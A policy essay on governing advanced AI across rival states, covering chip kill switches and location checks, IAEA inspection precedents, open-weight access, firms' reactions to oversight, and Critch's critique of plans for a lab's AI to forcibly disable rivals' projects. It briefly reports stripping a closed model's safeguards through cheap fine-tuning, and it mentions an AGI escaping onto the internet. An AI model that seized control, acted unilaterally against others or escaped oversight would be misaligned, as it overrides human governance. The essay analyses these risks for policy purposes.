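On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, hidden ways for an outsider to reach or control it. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for chips that report their location, and claimed American experts had said that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor, and the agency published no evidence of one. Chinese officials later discouraged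 companies from buying the H20 anyway.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which, within six months of becoming law, would require exported AI chips to carry a means of checking their location. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A week before the summons, the White House recommended exploring location checks in its AI Action Plan. But Congress had passed neither idea, so China was reacting as much to what the United States might do with later chips as to anything in the H20.

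It's hard to tell how much of this was fear. The Chinese government wanted companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and a security scare helped persuade them. It was also negotiating with the United States over tariffs. But even a government with no chip industry to promote would have had reason to worry, because a rival that can turn off your computers has a powerful weapon. The United States, too, had removed Huawei equipment from telephone networks because of what China might do through it.

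This is a problem for the design in which chips stop forbidden work by themselves. A Chinese official could see a device inside an American chip as an American-controlled switch, whatever its specification. Petrie and colleagues' hardware allows shared control of the rules, which might answer the objection, but China would have to examine the device and probably help make it. The H20 dispute can't show how China would treat a chip with shared control, because nobody has offered it one.

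### States without leading laboratories

Most governments have no leading AI laboratory and no prospect of one, and their main fear may be dependence. Gomes sets out this view in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). He advises the government of Brazil's Federal District but does not speak for Brazil. He cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 of the cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

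Countries without the chips to train a model can still download one with published weights and adapt it on ordinary servers. Gomes argues that if the leading powers restricted these open-weight models for safety, such countries would have to send their data to foreign companies or find models through unofficial channels. Regulators would then see less of what people were doing. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips before the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025.

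He also doubts that the restriction would remove the danger. Researchers have stripped the safeguards from a closed model through its developer's service, using as few as ten training examples and spending under 20 cents. That weakens the case for singling out open models, although a company can still cut off a customer who misuses its service.

Gomes would accept some enforcement, provided that models remain widely available. He would allow devices in the chips, including the kind Petrie and colleagues propose, and an institution that does some of what the IAEA does. His proposal resembles the nuclear bargain, in which states accept safeguards and keep a right to the technology. But he is one writer, and a government might find the devices harder to accept than he does.

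Governments have said most about access to AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that called for helping developing countries build AI capacity, and more than 140 countries sponsored it. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal for tests and audits attracted far fewer. The two positions are compatible, and some states support both. But a coalition that offered inspections without chips would be offering most countries the part of the bargain they have asked for less often.

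### Trade secrets under inspection

Governments, not companies, sign safeguards agreements, and they must then make companies keep accounts of their nuclear material and admit inspectors. During the NPT negotiations, companies in West Germany and Japan worked through their governments to limit what inspectors could see.

West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries to compete with American, British and French ones. Under the NPT, foreign inspectors would enter German and Japanese plants but had no right to enter their competitors' plants in the nuclear-weapon states. An inspector from a country that sold the same products could learn how a company enriched uranium or made fuel, and take that knowledge home. Konrad Adenauer, the former German chancellor, compared the draft treaty with the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

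INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements, reflects their concerns. It tells the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and to ask only for the information it needs. Four of its provisions matter most to companies:

- A state can have inspectors read especially sensitive design information on its own premises, so that the documents never go to Vienna.
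- It can ask the IAEA to draw a separate material balance area around a secret step in a process. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves without watching the step itself.
- Routine inspections cover only agreed "strategic points", an idea that researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany had developed, and rely on instruments where they can.
- The IAEA needs the state's consent to the inspectors it appoints.

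The agreement even limits how much time inspectors may spend. At a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum routine effort in inspector-days a year is

30 × √*E*

where *E* is the larger of the stock and the yearly throughput, in kilograms of plutonium or an equivalent amount of uranium. A minimum allowance applies to small plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would face at most about 2,680 inspector-days, and one four times as large would face only twice as many. The owner of a large plant therefore has less inspection to put up with for each kilogram, although the accounts of large plants are the ones that can hide the most.

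The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, so it includes a further safeguard for companies, called managed access. A state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that would help others build a bomb. These arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from getting credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on. During a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, a host may take measures such as removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and limiting inspectors to rooms they choose at random.

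In 2004, Brazil screened the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende from inspectors. It said it was protecting its own technology, but some outsiders suspected it was hiding where the technology had come from. Inspectors can't always tell commercial secrecy from secrecy for worse reasons. The IAEA eventually accepted an arrangement that let it check the material without a full view of the machines.

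An employee, not an inspector, committed the most damaging known theft of centrifuge secrets. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, took designs from a Dutch engineering company where he worked. AI companies face the same risk from their own staff, and a stolen model, unlike a centrifuge drawing, is ready to use.

The nuclear methods could be adapted in part. Evaluators could work on the company's own computers and leave with their conclusions but no files. Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. This is much like measuring uranium as it enters and leaves a secret process. The check wouldn't help an inspector who needs to know what a model can do, because that requires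 access to the model.

### How firms have reacted to AI oversight

Nvidia rejected remote shutdown soon after the Chinese summons. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post on the company's website titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He recalled the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to listen in and in which researchers soon found weaknesses.

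Reber's argument is strong against a secret switch that one government controls, but weaker against a public design that several governments have tested and none can operate alone. Any such device would still give attackers a new target. Nvidia also had a commercial motive, since it had sold about $17 billion of products to China in its last financial year and Chinese customers had just heard that its chips might be used against them.

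The company was less hostile to location checks when the customer controlled them. In December 2025 it announced software that lets a data centre's operator monitor its chips, including where they are. The software is optional, so a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act differed mainly in that it would have made a location check compulsory.

European law gives outsiders more power over the companies that develop models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that the law presumes to carry systemic risk, including those trained with more than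 10^25 operations, as Gomes explains. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, and a company can challenge a fine in court.

Companies reacted differently to this regime before the powers took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code of practice in 2025 that explains how to comply. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No company could opt out of the law itself while selling in Europe. The law puts pressure on companies through access to a market, as the NPT does on states through access to reactor fuel, and most of the large developers evidently judged the market worth the burden of complying.

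In September 2026 some developers offered more than the law required. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see things that a test of the finished product misses, such as how a company responds to a warning during training. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can usually decide what they see and when they leave.

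Rost considers voluntary commitments by the leading laboratories the weakest in design of the six oversight arrangements he compares, though they are the ones that currently apply to the most capable systems. Anthropic's and OpenAI's offers to let outsiders observe them may still show that companies object less to being watched than one might expect from Nvidia's post. But Nvidia was refusing to let an outsider stop its customers' machines, and the offers do not show that Anthropic or OpenAI would accept that.

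### Whether planning a pivotal act makes rivals race

Those companies were reacting to proposals that governments and other firms had made openly. Andrew Critch thinks a plan to stop everyone else's AI would do harm even if nobody carried it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he addresses people who want the first laboratory with a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, for example by hacking their computers or destroying their chips. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously held this view, though he thought the successful laboratories did not hold it.

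He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably cause it eventually. But he denies that the first laboratory must therefore attack the others. Well before it has AGI, he argues, the laboratory will have other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and they can then help bring in regulation.

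Planning an attack makes it harder for a laboratory to cooperate with other organizations, because its staff take an adversarial view of the world. As the team grows, they will also begin to distrust one another. People leave and talk, so competitors learn of the plan. Those competitors then see a race in which the winner takes control of everything. They fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they take more risks. Once the laboratory has its powerful system, it too will feel pressure to use the system quickly, before anyone can intervene.

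Critch thinks humanity should have the means to destroy hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a nation is developing one recklessly. But he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build and use those means.

A commenter whom Critch addresses as John defends unilateral acts because he sees no reason to expect that frightening demonstrations would lead governments to stop AI. He points out that governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though people know what a plague looks like and no giant industry backs the research. He concedes that planning a unilateral act causes problems, but thinks it multiplies the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after other players have reacted.

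Critch replies that John still looks at the act without the years of intention that lead up to it. The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody ends the acute risk period, and *r* the extra risk from the racing and fear that a unilateral plan provokes. If *p*ᵤ and *p*ₘ are the chances that a unilateral and a multilateral plan succeed, and success removes the danger, the unilateral plan is safer only when

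(1 − *p*ᵤ)(*c* + *r*) < (1 − *p*ₘ)*c*

Suppose the risk of catastrophe, *c*, is 50%, the multilateral plan has a 0.1% chance of success, and the unilateral plan has a 10% chance. The unilateral plan is a hundred times likelier to succeed, but it is still the worse choice if it raises *c* by more than about 5.5 percentage points. If its chance of success were 50%, it would be the better choice even if racing raised *c* to almost 100%. John's "orders of magnitude" comparison is therefore little help by itself in choosing between the plans, because a plan can be far likelier to succeed than a hopeless one and still probably fail.

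Another commenter doubts that a laboratory acting alone would have a high chance of success. A laboratory that melted the world's AI chips would make every government its enemy, and countries would rebuild the factories in a more hostile world. To prevent that, the laboratory would need an AI that could defeat armies or win over governments. Such an AI may be hardly easier to make safe than one that could be trusted with everything. John answers that an act need not anger governments if, for instance, the AI used persuasion, but that would do little to reassure anyone it would be used on.

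Defenders have a better reply in the discussion below Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. One reader, trying to paraphrase Yudkowsky, suggests that Critch's own example, in which many actors build an "AI immune system", also needs measures that are politically unthinkable today. If so, a multilateral plan might also frighten states and firms that hold out.

Critch offers predictions and his experience of the AI safety community, but cites no case in which such a plan leaked and competitors sped up. The nuclear and chip cases give his argument some support. Saddam gave Iraq's secret programme a clear mandate after the raid on Osirak, and China acted against the H20 partly because of bills that had not passed. But both cases involved governments, and Critch was writing mainly about companies. Davidad's coalition would also differ from the laboratory Critch describes,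 because it would recruit openly and vote. It would still have to say early whether its system might be used against outsiders, since they would otherwise assume that it might.

### Inspector or weapon

The same verified AI system could serve as an inspector or a weapon, so rivals would look at the arrangements around it. The evidence on which arrangements reassure rivals is uneven.

Reciprocity has the best record of getting states to accept inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson answered the German and Japanese complaint by offering to put American nuclear plants under IAEA safeguards, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 and Japan in 1970. Both countries also depended on American protection and won further concessions on how the IAEA would inspect them, so the offers were not the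 only reason they signed. But American negotiators clearly thought it would be hard to persuade states to accept inspection without reciprocity.

ABACC is a closer parallel for two rivals. Brazil and Argentina had each run secret nuclear work, and under ABACC their inspectors now visit each other's plants. Brazil praises the arrangement in the same statement that defends its refusal of the Additional Protocol, which suggests that it objects less to inspection itself than to terms set by others. The two countries had begun to trust each other before they founded the agency, so mutual inspection may have been a result of better relations as well as a cause. AI has no comparable arrangement yet. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to report incidents, but neither has offered to open a data centre to the other.

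The H20 dispute is the main evidence of how a government behaves when it suspects that its rival holds the off switch. Joint control has worked between allies. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted American Thor missiles that could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. No two adversaries have accepted a similar arrangement for anything as important as their main computers.

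Rost's test of non-domination helps explain the objection. An institution passes if nobody holds an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily with others. People under such a power have reason to complain even if its holder never uses it. In Rost's six cases, legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or stop an AI system, though he acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement. If he is right, a coalition that promised never to misuse its system, and kept the promise, would still leave a rival dissatisfied until the rival could challenge it.

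Shared benefits have brought states into agreements without making them trust the other parties. A Canadian reactor helped persuade South Korea to ratify the NPT, and the offer of Soviet reactors brought in North Korea, which later left. Recipients also resent conditions. Brazil told the 2026 conference that its right to peaceful nuclear technology was inalienable, and that attaching political conditions to it risked undermining confidence in the treaty. Lutnick's remark about addiction shows how a buyer can see a sale as a trap. A coalition might do better to offer other states a share in running the system than a discount on using it. Belfield thinks an American project with allies would be more legitimate than one run by a single state or by large companies, but he leaves agreements with adversaries, the states most likely to see the project as a weapon, to its last phase.

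Letting states refuse inspection measures has had mixed results. Most states with comprehensive safeguards agreements have accepted an Additional Protocol, though they could have declined, so a voluntary rule can spread widely. But some of the states that decline have advanced nuclear technology. A narrower right to refuse can also weaken inspections. In 2023, Iran invoked its right under its safeguards agreement to reject individual inspectors and barred several of the IAEA's most experienced.

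A coalition could require inspection but let its rivals choose the inspector. A state that distrusted the coalition's AI might accept a human team, a neutral country's system, or a verified AI of its own that both sides had examined. This would be slower and more expensive, and a human team might miss what the AI would catch. But it would let the state refuse the coalition's AI and still accept the limit.
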